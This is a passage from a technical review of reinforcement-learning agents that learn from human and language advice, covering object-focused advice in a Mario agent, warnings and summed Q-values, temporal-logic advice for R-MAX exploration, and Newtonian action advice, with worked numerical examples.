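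One of their examples is a problem with L steps and n options each, where only one full sequence is correct. The last column below applies their results to five steps with six options each, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty grows with | Five steps, six options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is right | nᴸ | 7,776 |
| Which step was the first mistake | n × L | 30 |
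| How to correct the first mistake | L | 5 |
| The whole correct sequence | constant | 1 |

If the agent knows where its first mistake is, it can get each step right before moving on to the next, trying at most six options per step. With a correction, it doesn't need to try the options at all. Xu and colleagues also proved that learning from language is no harder than learning from reward by this measure, provided the feedback distinguishes any two explanations that predict different rewards.

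Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis about the task that the feedback has not contradicted. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest reward under any of them. A version built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better at Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model prompted to reason and then choose a single action.

The proofs assume that the agent can tell whether a remark is consistent with a given hypothesis, which is hard when the advice has an unclear scope. An agent that doesn't know whether "jump on enemies" includes an enemy overhead can't tell which hypotheses the sentence rules out. The basic setting also has no changing states, since each attempt is a single choice followed by a remark.

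Some feedback has too little structure to guarantee that it saves experience. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (2024) studies a teacher who sees the agent's response and gives an instruction that the response would have suited. In general, learning from this feedback can take an impractical number of examples. It becomes manageable if a small number of underlying factors determine what the teacher says, because the regret then depends on the number of factors rather than the number of possible instructions or responses.

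Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, addressed the risk of misreading a user's remark. A user who rejects a film with "I wanted something from the 90s" has named a requirement that also rules out many other films. Their method, TRACE, treats the requirement as tentative. It recommends films that meet the requirement, and adopts it only if the user's replies don't contradict it over several rounds. Unlike a game's reward, these replies are evidence of what the user meant.

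If there are H possible requirements, an agent that learns only whether its current guess is contradicted needs a number of tests roughly proportional to H. If remarks also name missing requirements, the number is roughly proportional to K/p, where K is the number of true requirements and p is the chance of extracting a missing one from an informative remark. The second result assumes that every extracted requirement is genuine. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 3 true requirements among 60 candidates, the agent tested 18 candidates on average when the feedback named requirements and 51 when it did not.

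In film recommendation, TRACE, which tests each interpretation before adopting it, succeeded in 90% of runs, while the best method that adopted every extracted requirement immediately succeeded in 23%. When Li and colleagues corrupted half of the extracted requirements, these figures fell to 60% and 8%. TRACE's robustness depends on recognising when a reply contradicts its current guess. In the variant without named requirements, replacing a rule-based contradiction detector with a language model cut the share of runs that ever produced an acceptable list from 57% to 21%.

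## Mario agents told what to do about each object

If an agent has a separate table for each class of object, it can store advice about a class in that class's table. Krening and colleagues used this approach, which they called object-focused advice, in their Mario agent. Like the Space Invaders player of Cobo and colleagues, the agent learns from each object separately, but as described it has no risk thresholds. The adviser supplies a list of objects and a matching list of actions, so that "coin" might go with "jump right". The lists don't include distance, direction or speed. The agent first treats the action as suitable for the object in every situation. It then tries the action in each situation it meets, and keeps it where it earns more reward than the alternatives.

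### How the agent tries the advice and then drops it

An object's state is its horizontal and vertical position relative to Mario, plus whether Mario can jump. The first time a coin appears above and to the right of Mario, the agent adds a row for that state to the coin table. The row has a Q-value for each action, a count of how often the agent has followed the advice in that state, and a limit on that count, which is 25 in Krening and colleagues' example. It also has a placeholder Q-value for the advice itself. The placeholder is much larger than any reward in the game.

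At every step, the agent goes through the same routine:

1. It identifies the objects in view and uses the last reward to update the Q-values for the objects it saw one step earlier. If it followed the advice for one of those objects, it adds 1 to that object state's count.
2. It creates a row for any object state it hasn't met before.
3. With probability ε, it takes a random action.
4. Otherwise, it looks for the highest Q-value across all the objects in view. If an object still has its placeholder, that is the highest value, and the agent takes the advised action.

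When the count reaches 25, the agent deletes the placeholder. It then chooses its action in that object state using the ordinary Q-values, which it has been updating all along. If the advised action has the highest Q-value, the agent keeps taking it. Otherwise, it switches to the action that does.

The count is separate for each object state, so a state the agent first reaches after 300 games still gets its full 25 tries. The soccer players' advice lost influence as they played more games, whether or not they had tested it.

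The agent also keeps the placeholder separate from the ordinary Q-values and never uses it in an update, so once the placeholder is gone, the Q-values reflect only the agent's experience. A simpler program could start the advised action's Q-value at 2,000, but with a learning rate of 0.1, an action that earns nothing would need about 50 tries for its Q-value to fall to 10. The inflated value would also spread to other states, because each update uses the best Q-value in the next state.

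Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, showed that advice can disrupt learning when it is built into an agent's Q-values. Their agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up a box in the next room. The advice came from a program written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, in which the researchers replaced some parts with random actions. When they pretrained the agent's Q-values on the program's actions, the agent did well at first, but its reward fell to nearly zero between 500,000 and 1 million steps. With one part of the program replaced, the reward had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7 after 2 million steps. They also tried giving all actions in a state the same starting value, based on how promising the state was. Most agents advised by a program with one part replaced then reached a reward of about 0.9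 within 500,000 steps, with no collapse.

### What 25 tries cost

For coins, chasms and other fixed objects, the Mario agent looks only at the 3-by-3 grid of blocks around Mario. An object can be in any of nine positions, and Mario is either able or unable to jump, which gives 18 object states. At 25 advised steps per state, 450 steps are enough to test the advice in all of them. Fewer may be enough, because one jump can count as a try for several coins at once. Krening and colleagues trained each agent for 500 trials, so 450 steps is less than one advised step per trial.

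Advice about enemies takes more tries to test, because the agent takes account of enemies anywhere on the screen. The game represents the surroundings as a 22-by-22 grid. If the agent rounds enemy positions to that grid, each type of enemy has 968 object states, and testing the advice in all of them takes 24,200 tries. In most of these states, the enemy is too far away for a jump to make much difference.

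Some rounding is essential because the game reports enemy positions as continuous numbers. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, measured how rarely an exact continuous state recurs. Their agents stored each piece of advice with the state in which they received it. An agent balancing a pole on a cart found an exact match 18 times on average, and one controlling a simulated four-legged robot never did. When the agents looked for similar states instead, using one of the encoders tested, they averaged 28,025 and 119,721 matches, respectively. Without rounding, a Mario agent would have the opposite problem. Its advice would never expire, because nearly every enemy would be in a new object state with 25 fresh tries.

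The number of tries matters most where the advice is harmful. Suppose the agent loses 50 points for an injury and the other actions have Q-values of 0. After one injury, the advised action's Q-value is −5, which already gives the agent a reason to stop. The placeholder makes it repeat the mistake another 24 times, and then do the same in the next object state where the advice is bad. In a video game this only wastes time, but repeated injuries might destroy a robot.

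Stopping sooner also has a drawback. If a jump clears a chasm 84% of the time, it will fail on the first try in about one object state in six, and an agent that gave up after one failure would discard good advice there. Twenty-five updates protect against this because, at a learning rate of 0.1, they move a Q-value 93% of the way to a constant target. Krening and colleagues did not report how other limits would have performed.

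The placeholder also outranks everything the agent has learned about other objects. Suppose the agent has learned to jump at the edge of a chasm, and the advice for coins is to move right. If a coin appears in a position where this advice still has tries left, the agent will move Mario right, even into the chasm. If two objects have placeholders of the same size, the published algorithm follows the advice for whichever object comes first in its list.

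### Three ways of asking five people

Krening and colleagues recruited five people, who played Mario until they were comfortable with it and then all completed three explanation tasks in the same order. For the free-form explanation, the experimenter asked them to explain the game to someone who knew nothing about it. For the structured explanation, they gave one action per object, using the template "When Mario encounters an object, he should do this action." For the survey, they saw pictures of the objects and chose from a list of actions.

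| Format | Usable advice | People who gave advice about chasms |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 19 sentences | 0 of 5 |
| Structured | 27 sentences | 3 of 5 |
| Survey | An action for every object | 5 of 5 |

Chasms were the leading cause of death in the game, yet nobody said what to do about them until prompted. The structured format produced more usable sentences than the free-form one, but nearly all of them said to jump, and Mario can't finish the level by only jumping straight up. Krening and colleagues attributed the repetitive advice to the mental effort of remembering the objects while fitting an answer to the template.

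That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The participants had just explained the game at length, and "jump" may have been short for "jump over it". The template also asked for a single action, although several people wanted to describe a sequence, such as speeding up and then jumping over a chasm. The researchers trained the agents only on the survey answers, so they judged the structured advice by reading it, without testing how an agent performed with it.

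The survey made people choose between actions such as "jump right" and "jump left". In their own words, people said things like "jump on an enemy" or "get the coin", which make sense whichever side of Mario the object is on. Someone who picks "jump right" for coins is presumably picturing a coin on the right, but the agent will also jump right when the coin is on the left. So at least some of the overgeneralisation that the agent has to correct comes from the survey's list of actions rather than from what the adviser meant. Krening and colleagues suggested letting people name higher-level actions like "get", and perhaps using a planner to work out the button presses.

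None of the five people gave numbers, which supports the case for a method that doesn't need them. But five people are too few to show how common this is. Even if 45% of people gave numbers, about one in twenty samples of five would include none who did.

### Telling advice from warnings

Free-form speech mixes recommendations with warnings, and an agent that confuses the two will do the opposite of what the person wanted. Krening and colleagues tried to separate them with sentiment analysis, which classifies text by tone. They used software from Stanford University that had been trained on film reviews. They treated positive and neutral sentences as recommendations and negative ones as warnings.

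The software often mistook advice for warnings because people describe Mario in violent terms even when they are recommending something. For example, it marked "There are holes in the ground you should jump over" as negative. Only 47% of the free-form sentences it marked as negative were really warnings, and only 16% of the structured ones were. The researchers then split each sentence marked as negative into clauses and treated it as advice if at least half the clauses were positive or neutral. The example counts as advice under this rule because the clause about holes is negative and the clause about jumping is neutral. The change raised accuracy from 56% to 83% for free-form explanations and from 50% to 86% for structured ones.

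The second improvement is less impressive than it looks, because only 4 of the 44 structured sentences were warnings, and a program that treated every sentence as advice would have been right 91% of the time. After the splitting, the filter still labeled three structured sentences as warnings, but two of those were actually advice, so it identified at most one of the four real warnings. An agent that mistook "do not walk right into an enemy" for advice would walk right as many as 25 times in each enemy state. This could not happen to the agents in the experiment, because the survey had already paired objects with actions.

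### Chasms and Goombas

The researchers trained a separate agent on each participant's survey answers, one on deliberately bad advice and one with no advice. The clearest result was that, after 400 trials, the agent with the best advice fell into about 16% of the chasms it encountered, compared with 34% for the agents with bad advice or no advice.

The 16% comes from the best of the five participants, whom Krening and colleagues chose by how much reward the agents earned. They assigned the labels "good", "mediocre" and "bad" in the same way, so good advice led to better results partly by definition. Still, at least one person's choice of a single action, with no conditions attached, was enough to halve the number of falls.

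The agent's Q-values also show that it learned where advice applies. For Goombas, a common type of walking enemy, the advice was to jump right quickly. The agent learned by trial, without being told, that this was good when the Goomba was to Mario's right, neither too close nor too far away, and bad when the Goomba was directly overhead.

### Why mediocre advice lasts longer than terrible advice

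One of the researchers wrote the deliberately bad (adversarial) advice, choosing actions that should earn as little reward as possible, such as standing still while an enemy approaches. The agent given this advice recovered quickly and eventually did as well as the agent given none. When a coin was above and to the right of Mario, the agent could take longer to recover from mediocre advice than from adversarial advice.

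The difference comes from the Q-values. Suppose the advised action loses 10 points each time, the other actions start at 0, and later rewards don't matter. After 25 tries, the advised action's Q-value is −9.3, so the agent abandons it as soon as the placeholder is gone. Now suppose the advised action earns 5 points and another action would earn 8. After 25 tries, the advised action's Q-value is 4.6, while the better action's is still 0 if the agent hasn't tried it. The agent has to try the better action about ten times before its Q-value is higher, and all of those tries have to come from random exploration. With ε = 0.15, the lowest rate in the experiment, and six possible actions, that takes about 400 visits to that object state.

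How much the agent learns about the other actions during the 25 tries depends on when it meets the object state, because the agents began with ε = 0.8 and explored less as training went on. The table again assumes six actions, and a random step that matches the advice counts as a try.

| Exploration rate | Visits needed for 25 tries | Tries of each other action by then | Chance of five advised actions in a row |
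|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 75 | 10 | 1 in 243 |
| 0.15 | 29 | 0.7 | 1 in 2 |

Early on, the agent tests the alternatives about as often as it needs to, but it rarely follows the advice for several steps in a row. Later it can complete a long manoeuvre but learns almost nothing about the alternatives. Mario's momentum adds to the problem, because a key's effect depends on how long the player has held it. A better action may therefore look poor if the agent never takes it twice in a row. Krening and colleagues gave this as one reason for the slow recovery.

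An agent that never stops following advice may not recover from wrong advice at all. Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, tested a Q-learner that obeyed a simulated teacher whenever the teacher was available, throughout training. Wrong advice was always the action with the lowest Q-value in the teacher's own table. The system failed badly when less than about 60% of the advice was correct. The goal also moved every ten episodes, which made the task harder than Mario in one respect because the agent's own experience kept going out of date. This may have contributed to the failure.

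### Whether advice does what exploration can't

Krening and colleagues argued that advice lets an agent quickly extend a policy to parts of the state space that are hard to learn about by exploring. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not count which object states their agents visited. The chasm result fits their argument, since clearing a chasm takes several well-chosen actions in a row, and after 400 trials the agent without advice was still falling into twice as many chasms as the agent with advice.

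Kadkol and Wong test this more directly. In an empty room where the agent only had to walk to a goal, ordinary exploration worked, and advice mainly sped up early learning. In the task with the key, door and box, an agent without advice earned almost no reward throughout training. Even damaged advice was enough for the agent to solve this task, but how quickly it learned depended on which part was damaged. Replacing the instruction for opening the door with random actions made little difference, because an agent standing at the door soon finds the right action by chance. Replacing the instructions for finding the box slowed learning the most, because the agent was least likely to find the right actions for that step by chance.

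In Mario, only the person generalises across object states. The agent prunes the advice one state at a time, and nothing it learns in one state carries over to another. After 25 injuries from jumping at a Goomba one block overhead, it will try the same jump 25 times with a Goomba two blocks overhead. If the advice for coins has failed in 17 of the 18 object states, the agent will still follow it in the last one. This avoids rejecting advice that works in only a few unusual states, but a person would doubt the advice much sooner.

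The agent follows the advice by default in any object state it has never visited. It therefore follows advice both in states where the advice has worked and in states where it has yet to test it. Advice can also help the agent reach new states, since a Mario who gets across a chasm sees more of the level. The agent then follows the same advice there, again without having tested it.

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built an agent that does carry lessons from one position to another. It plays simple games made of coloured squares, and keeps 20 candidate sets of rules, such as "yellow kills the player". After it receives a written message L and some experience E, it judges each set of rules T by

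P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

The last term favours simpler rules. The agent estimates P(E | T) by simulating the game under those rules, and P(L | T) by asking a language model how likely someone who believed the rules would be to write that message. A rule about yellow squares applies to every yellow square, so one fatal collision is evidence about all of them.

With advice from earlier human players, this agent needed a median of 1.25 attempts instead of 2.5. The same kind of advice reduced the median for people from 4 to 2.25. A standard deep reinforcement learning agent completed no levels in ten lives. The comparison favours the agent with rules, however, because Colas and colleagues gave it the language in which the games were written, so it knew from the start which types of objects and collisions were possible. A Mario agent has no such list of possible rules for how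 a jump depends on distance and momentum.

### The speed that the agent can't see

The Mario agent can't find some limits of the advice, however often it tries, because its object states don't include Mario's speed or whether he is in the air. For example, a jump over a chasm has the same Q-value whether Mario approaches fast or slowly.

The small field of view makes this worse. The agent can detect a chasm only within one block of Mario. Some participants wanted Mario to speed up before jumping, but the run-up has to start before the agent can detect the chasm. This could be why even the best agent fell into about one chasm in six, although Krening and colleagues did not test an agent whose input included its speed.

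Adding four levels of speed to the object state would raise the number of states from 18 to 72 and the number of tries needed for testing from 450 to 1,800. The agent could instead remember an object's last few positions and work out its speed from how far it has moved. Liang and Cruz tried something similar with the four-legged robot, hiding the speed of its body from the learner. Their system compared the last 16 states to decide where to reuse advice, and early in training it learned much faster than systems that used the advice in other ways. Some of the gain may have come from pretraining the system on the teacher's actions. They also found that a looser standard of similarity helped at first, but later the agent kept applying advice that no longer suited it, which kept it from settling on a good policy.

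### Warnings and the return of summing

A warning discourages one action with a large negative placeholder. It affects the agent's choice only if the agent sums Q-values across objects instead of following the highest single one.

In one example, a Mario agent has a coin and an enemy in view. The advice is to move right for coins and to jump right for enemies. The warnings are not to move left for coins and not to walk right for enemies. Without the warnings, an agent that looks at one object at a time might follow the advice about the coin and walk into the enemy.

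| | Move left | Move right | Jump right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, at the start | −2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Enemy, at the start | 0 | −2,000 | 2,000 |
| **Total at the start** | **−2,000** | **0** | **2,000** |
| Coin, after learning | −1 | 10 | 10 |
| Enemy, after learning | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| **Total after learning** | **−1** | **−40** | **60** |

The agent jumps right both before and after learning, but its ranking of the other two actions, moving right and moving left, reverses. At the start, all advice and warnings have equal weight, so moving right looks better than moving left. The agent then learns from experience that walking into an enemy is far worse than missing a coin.

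Equal weights can cause accidents before the agent has learned this. With three coins in view instead of one, moving right totals 3 × 2,000 − 2,000 = 4,000, while jumping right still totals 2,000, so the agent walks into the enemy. The same can happen when the placeholders run out at different times. If the agent has finished testing the enemy's state but the coin is in a new position, moving right again scores higher, with 2,000 − 50 = 1,950 against 50 for jumping right.

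Krening and colleagues reported that agents with both advice and warnings earned about twice as much reward as agents with advice alone. They plotted this comparison for coins, using one participant's advice. Because the agents with warnings also summed Q-values, either change could have produced the gain. Testing an agent that summed Q-values but received no warnings would have separated the two effects.

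Summing also brings back the illusion of control, in which the total includes rewards that the agent can't collect together. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this leaves an agent stuck. Suppose three fruits are two steps away in three different directions, and a wall blocks the fourth. If the agent walks into the wall, it stays where it is and each fruit is worth γ², for a total of 3γ². If it moves towards one fruit, that fruit is worth γ, but the other two are farther away and worth γ³ each, for a total of γ + 2γ³. With γ = 0.95, the value used in Mario, the totals are 2.71 for walking into the wall and 2.66 for moving towards a fruit. The agent therefore walks into the wall at every step, as it would for any γ above 0.5.

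Mario's moving enemies may often break such a tie, and the agents with warnings did well despite the risk. Laroche and colleagues proposed a different remedy: each table estimates the reward from what the combined agent will actually do next, instead of from what would be best for one object. This method scored well in a fruit-collecting game with ghosts, even when they added noise.

Evidence from other agents suggests that warnings are useful in their own right. Colas and colleagues found that warnings about dangers were associated with 37% to 67% fewer deaths in four of their ten games, both for people and for their agent, which doesn't sum Q-values. Most of the messages also explained how the game worked, so the warnings may not account for the entire reduction.

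A warning gives an agent less information than a recommendation, because it leaves seven of eight possible actions open instead of singling out one. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) addresses this problem for robots whose training data contain only positive instructions, such as "pick up the hamburger". The researchers pair each negative instruction with the behaviour it excludes and a set of positive instructions that would satisfy it. This gives the robot examples of what to do instead, whereas the Mario agent has to discover the alternatives for itself.

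Mistaken warnings are also harder to detect than mistaken advice to do something, because an agent that obeys a warning never finds out what would have happened otherwise. In one of the games Colas and colleagues used, a message wrongly warned that green squares were dangerous. The person who read it and the agent that received it both avoided green squares for their first three episodes, while other players touched them five times on average. The Mario agent has some protection against this because its random steps will occasionally include the forbidden action.

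## Grid-world agents guided by advice in temporal logic

The Mario agents took advice as one action per object, so an adviser couldn't tell them to "get the key", because no single button press does that. In *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) let the adviser say what should happen and in what order. Their examples include "Turn out the lights before you leave the office" and "Always avoid potholes in the road". The agent works out the actions itself and uses the advice only to decide what to try first.

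### From a sentence to a formula

The adviser writes in linear temporal logic, a notation that computer scientists first used to check how programs behave over time. It starts from statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as at(key), which is true when the agent is on the same square as the key. Three operators place these statements in time:

- always(p): p is true now and at every later step.
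- eventually(p): p is true now or at some later step.
- next(p): p is true one step from now.

"Always avoid potholes" becomes always(not at(pothole)), with one such condition for each pothole. "Get the key and then go to the door" becomes

eventually( at(key) and next( eventually( at(door) ) ) )

The formula is true if the agent is at the key at some step and at the door at a later step. Without "next", it would also be true if the agent were at both places in the same step.

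Each part of the formula applies for a stretch of time. The part about the key applies until the agent has been to the key, and then the part about the door applies. The formula doesn't mention distances or actions. To track which part applies, a program converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram of stages with a condition for moving from one to the next. This one has three stages: key still to get, door still to reach, and done. With "always avoid nails", a single step onto a nail makes the formula false for the rest of the game, but the agent keeps following the warning because the other nails are still worth avoiding.

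### How R-MAX explores

The agent learns with R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002). R-MAX builds a model of the game, recording the reward for each action in each state and how often each next state followed, whereas Q-learning stores only how good each action is. A state-action pair counts as unknown until the agent has tried it a set number of times. If actions always have the same result, one try is enough.

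In the model, every unknown pair gives the highest reward in the game, Rmax. The agent computes the best plan for this model and follows it. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, over a suitable number of steps, such a plan either earns an average reward within α of the best achievable or reaches an unknown pair with a probability of at least α/Rmax. Since the number of pairs is finite, the agent can't keep discovering new ones forever, so it must eventually do well.

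The agent usually heads for the nearest unknown pair. This is thorough but slow, because the agent gives walking into a wall for the first time the same priority as walking towards the key.

### Ranking what to try next

Advice changes which unknown pair the agent heads for. To follow "get the key", it needs some idea of how to reach a key, so Toro Icarte and colleagues gave it a background-knowledge function, a rough estimate of how many more steps it will take to make a statement true. For being at an object, the estimate is

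steps left after the action = horizontal distance + vertical distance + Δ

The agent measures each distance from its current square to the object. Δ is −1 if the action points towards the object and +1 if it doesn't. If the key is three squares to the right, the estimate is 2 for moving right and 4 for every other move, even if a wall is in the way. The agent uses the larger estimate when a condition joins two statements with "and", and the smaller one when it joins them with "or".

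The agent then looks up which conditions would move the advice on to its next stage, and scores every unknown pair by how close it comes to meeting one of them. It also checks which actions seem to break a warning. It heads for the lowest-scoring unknown pair that breaks no warning, choosing the nearest if there is a tie. It tries a pair that breaks a warning only when every unknown pair within reach does so. A poster for *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an earlier version of the work, describes a simpler rule that adds 1,000 to the score of any action that breaks a warning, with much the same effect.

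### A grid with six squares

In these grid worlds, each move costs 1 point, a move onto nails costs 10 instead, and reaching the door with the key earns 1,000 and ends the game. The agent picks up the key by walking onto it, and can't enter the door's square without it. A very small example looks like this:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | empty | key | empty |
| **Bottom** | start | nails | door |

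Suppose the advice is to get the key and then go to the door, while avoiding nails. At the start, the key is two squares away. Moving up or right scores 1, and moving left or down scores 3. Moving right would put the agent on the nails, so it goes up. From there, it moves right, which scores 0, and gets the key.

This example assumes that a key no longer counts as a target once the agent is carrying it. The door is now two squares away, and moving right or down scores 1. Moving down would land the agent on the nails, so it goes right and then down to the door.

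Without advice, the agent tries whatever is untried nearby. The table is for an agent that breaks ties in the order up, down, left, right. In the last row, the agent has the misleading advice to go to the nails.

| Advice | Order of moves | Moves to reach the door | Times on nails | Best route known by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | up, up, down, down, left, right, up, up, down, up, left, up, down, up, left, right, right, up, down | 19 | 2 | 988 points |
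| Key, then door, avoid nails | up, right, right, down | 4 | 0 | 997 points |
| Go to the nails | right, up, down, up, down, down, left, right, right | 9 | 4 | 979 points |

Without advice, seven of the agent's 19 moves run into walls. The misleading advice gets the agent to the door sooner than no advice does only because the nails are next to both the key and the door.

None of the three agents has finished exploring at this point. Each agent can be in eight states, counting each square separately with and without the key, and has four actions in each state, so it has 32 state-action pairs to try. Once the agents have tried them all, they have the same model and the same best route, worth 997 points.

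### Results on larger grids

Toro Icarte and colleagues first tested the method in a 25-by-50 room with a key, a door and nails, doing 20 runs with each kind of advice. Every 100 training steps, they measured the best policy the agent could work out from the pairs it knew.

Agents told to get the key, or to get it and go to the door, soon found a policy that followed the advice. But the key-and-door agent's first policy took the shortest route, which went over the nails. Both agents took longer to find the best policy than the agent without advice, even though that agent did poorly at first. An agent that heads straight for a target leaves the surrounding squares unexplored, and the better route may cross some of them. The agent told to go to every nail also did poorly at first, but it too converged to the best policy.

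The second test used ten random maps, each a row of four 25-by-25 rooms. Walls, nails and holes each had a one in nine chance of filling any given square. An agent that entered a hole lost 1,000 points, and the game ended. Each room also contained a key and three cookies worth 10 points each. The agents trained for 50,000 steps, five times per map.

| Advice | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Never reached the last door |
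| For every key, get it and then go to a door | Always fell into a hole before reaching its target |
| Avoid nails and holes | Did better than with either of the above |
| Both pieces of advice, with or without "get all the cookies" | Did best |

So advice about the dangers was useful without advice about the goal, but not the other way round.

The number of states probably explains much of the agent's failure without advice. If the state includes which of the 12 cookies are left, each square corresponds to 2¹² = 4,096 states. The 2,500 squares then give about 10 million states, before counting keys and doors, and the agent can reach at most 0.5% of them in 50,000 steps. Each time the agent eats a cookie, the squares it has already explored count as new states.

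### Why misleading advice doesn't stop the agent learning

The convergence proof is short. If an action always has the same result in a given state, the agent needs to try each state-action pair only once to learn what it does. Advice changes the order in which the agent tries pairs but never rules any out. The agent keeps exploring as long as it can reach an untried pair, so after a finite number of steps it has tried every pair it can reach. It then calculates its policy from the observed rewards and transitions, without using the advice.

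Earlier ways of giving R-MAX prior knowledge place stricter requirements on that knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) analyses a version that starts from a person's estimates of the Q-values. Its guarantee requires every estimate to be at least as high as the true value, much like the condition in Golowich and Moitra's work. An estimate that is too low can make the agent avoid a good action permanently. Advice that only sets the order of exploration doesn't have to meet this condition.

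The proof doesn't cover games that involve chance. The 2017 paper stated that the agent would still converge to a near-optimal policy in such games, but the 2018 paper describes this only as an expectation that needs further investigation. Brafman and Tennenholtz's result doesn't settle the question, because their proof is about an agent that follows the best plan under the optimistic model. An agent that instead heads for the pair with the lowest score may spend a long time trying to reach a state it seldom gets to.

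There is some experimental evidence, though. In slides for a 2018 talk, the researchers reported tests in which each move failed with probability 0.2. They used a different learner, which gives rarely tried actions a bonus that shrinks with experience. Early results were worse when the advice was less complete, and the agent recovered from being told to go to every nail. This learner uses the advice scores only in its starting values, but it also replaces each reward R with

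(1 − α)R − α

where α sets the weight of the advice. With α = 0.5, a normal move still costs 1 point, but a move onto nails costs 5.5 instead of 10. Going six steps out of the way to avoid a nail is worthwhile under the real rewards but not under these. If the agent chose its final policy using the altered rewards, it could settle on the wrong route even with unlimited experience.

Advice can do more damage when it replaces the agent's own choices. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents that ask a language model what to do in two tasks. An agent that asked at nearly every step, about 3,400 times, did significantly worse on both tasks than one that never asked, because the model's mistakes kept overriding the agent's improving policy. When an agent asked only about 80 times, the advice raised the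 average score by 0.03 on one task and made no significant difference on the other.

A drawback of Toro Icarte and colleagues' guarantee is that, to know every pair, the agent has to try the actions it was warned about, including stepping into every hole it can reach. This does no harm in a simulation, but a delivery robot told to avoid potholes would eventually drive into them. The agent will also end up ignoring a warning that protects something the reward leaves out, like the varnish on the oak table, wherever ignoring it earns more reward. Such a warning has to be a hard constraint, which rules the action out altogether. Toro Icarte and colleagues listed combining advice with hard constraints as future work.

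### What the method costs

R-MAX needs a separate record for every state-action pair. Strehl and colleagues' worst-case bound on the number of steps on which the agent acts badly grows with S²A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Doubling the number of states quadruples the bound. In a continuous space, where exact states hardly ever recur, nearly every pair would stay unknown. Advice can lead the agent to a good policy long before it has explored everything, but the guarantee that the agent recovers from bad advice depends on full exploration.

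Long formulas also require more computation. Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026) note in *Live LTL Progress Tracking* that building automata from formulas takes a lot of computation, which is one reason practical examples tend to be simple. Toro Icarte and colleagues reduced the computation by building several small automata instead of one large one.

Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024), in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, used temporal logic to guide exploration in continuous systems. They estimate a value for each stage of the automaton built from the formula, and give the agent extra reward for moving to a stage with a higher value. However, the formula is the task itself, so the agent never has to find out that the formula is wrong.

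The grid-world agent doesn't learn to distrust bad advice either. If the key is behind a wall, the estimated distance stays the same no matter how often the agent hits the wall, and untried moves near the key keep their low scores. *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* (Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021) presents a learner that can reject advice. The adviser states which sequences of events could earn a reward, for example that the agent can't earn one until it has visited room b. If the agent earns a reward from a sequence that the advice ruled out, it discards that piece of advice. This learner needs no background-knowledge function, but its advice only narrows down what might earn a reward and doesn't show the agent how to earn it.

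### Who supplies the background knowledge

The adviser doesn't have to give distances or button presses, but somebody has to specify how the terms in the advice relate to the game. In the grid worlds, the researchers wrote the distance estimate by hand, and the program also needed the position of every object and a way to tell which statements were true in each state. Counting squares on a grid is easy, but estimating how many actions a robot needs to turn out the lights is much harder. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggested that an agent could learn these estimates but did not test this.

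Kadkol and Wong had a language model write both the advice programs and the code to detect things such as a key directly ahead. But for advice that used the full state of the game, they supplied ready-made functions for checking the agent's location and walking to an object. They also watched each program run and described its mistakes to the model. The empty-room task needed no corrections, and the longest task needed about six.

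Another option is to learn the formulas from recordings of good and bad play, as Skaisgiris, Veronese and Meli (2026) did in *Learning Symbolic Temporal Advice for Guiding Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent is a rover that has to collect valuable rocks and leave worthless ones. One of the learned rules is to sample a rock if its chance of being valuable is above 50% and the rover will later check a rock from a distance. Q-learning with the temporal rules did better than unaided Q-learning on all three grid sizes tested, and rules learned on small maps also worked on larger ones. With rules that didn't refer to time, the agent did worse than with no advice. A person still had to define the features the rules could use, such as a rock's distance and its chance of being valuable.

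## Advice that is kept, reused and corrected by exceptions

The grid-world agents received all their advice before they started exploring. A person can also watch an agent learn and give advice when something goes wrong. The agent then has to decide how long to follow advice such as "go right", and in which other states to use it.

Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, based their answer on simple physics. A pushed object keeps moving until friction stops it, and in the same way their agent follows an instruction for a fixed number of steps before it returns to choosing its own actions. The designer calculates this number, S, as

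S = Δt × U

where Δt is how many seconds an instruction should last and U is the number of steps per second in the game. Krening and Feigh suggest starting with 2 to 8 seconds. At two steps per second, an instruction that lasts 3 seconds covers 6 steps.

The agent also stores the instruction for the state in which the person gave it. It does the same for each state it passes through while the instruction is in force, unless that state already has one. Whenever it returns to one of these states, it follows the stored instruction again. The person can replace an instruction by giving a new one in the same state. Unlike the Mario agent, this agent never drops advice because of poor rewards. It uses what it has learned from rewards only in states without a stored instruction.

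### How long an instruction should last

Krening and Feigh first tested the agent with simulated advisers. In their game, Radiation World, the agent has to find an injured person and bring them to the exit while avoiding a radiation leak. With S = 5, the agent needed only the instructions "down" and "right" to finish in 10 steps with a reward of 102 in every episode, including the first. This route runs next to the radiation. With four instructions describing a route farther from it, the agent took 12 steps and earned 100.

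This agent stays on the longer route because its teacher asked for it, whereas an agent that went by reward would eventually switch to the shorter route for the extra 2 points. Krening and Feigh wanted this result because they expected people to feel powerless if the agent gradually abandoned their instructions. Because it follows advice over reward, their agent could also respect a wish that the reward leaves out, such as keeping the strong cleaner off the oak table.

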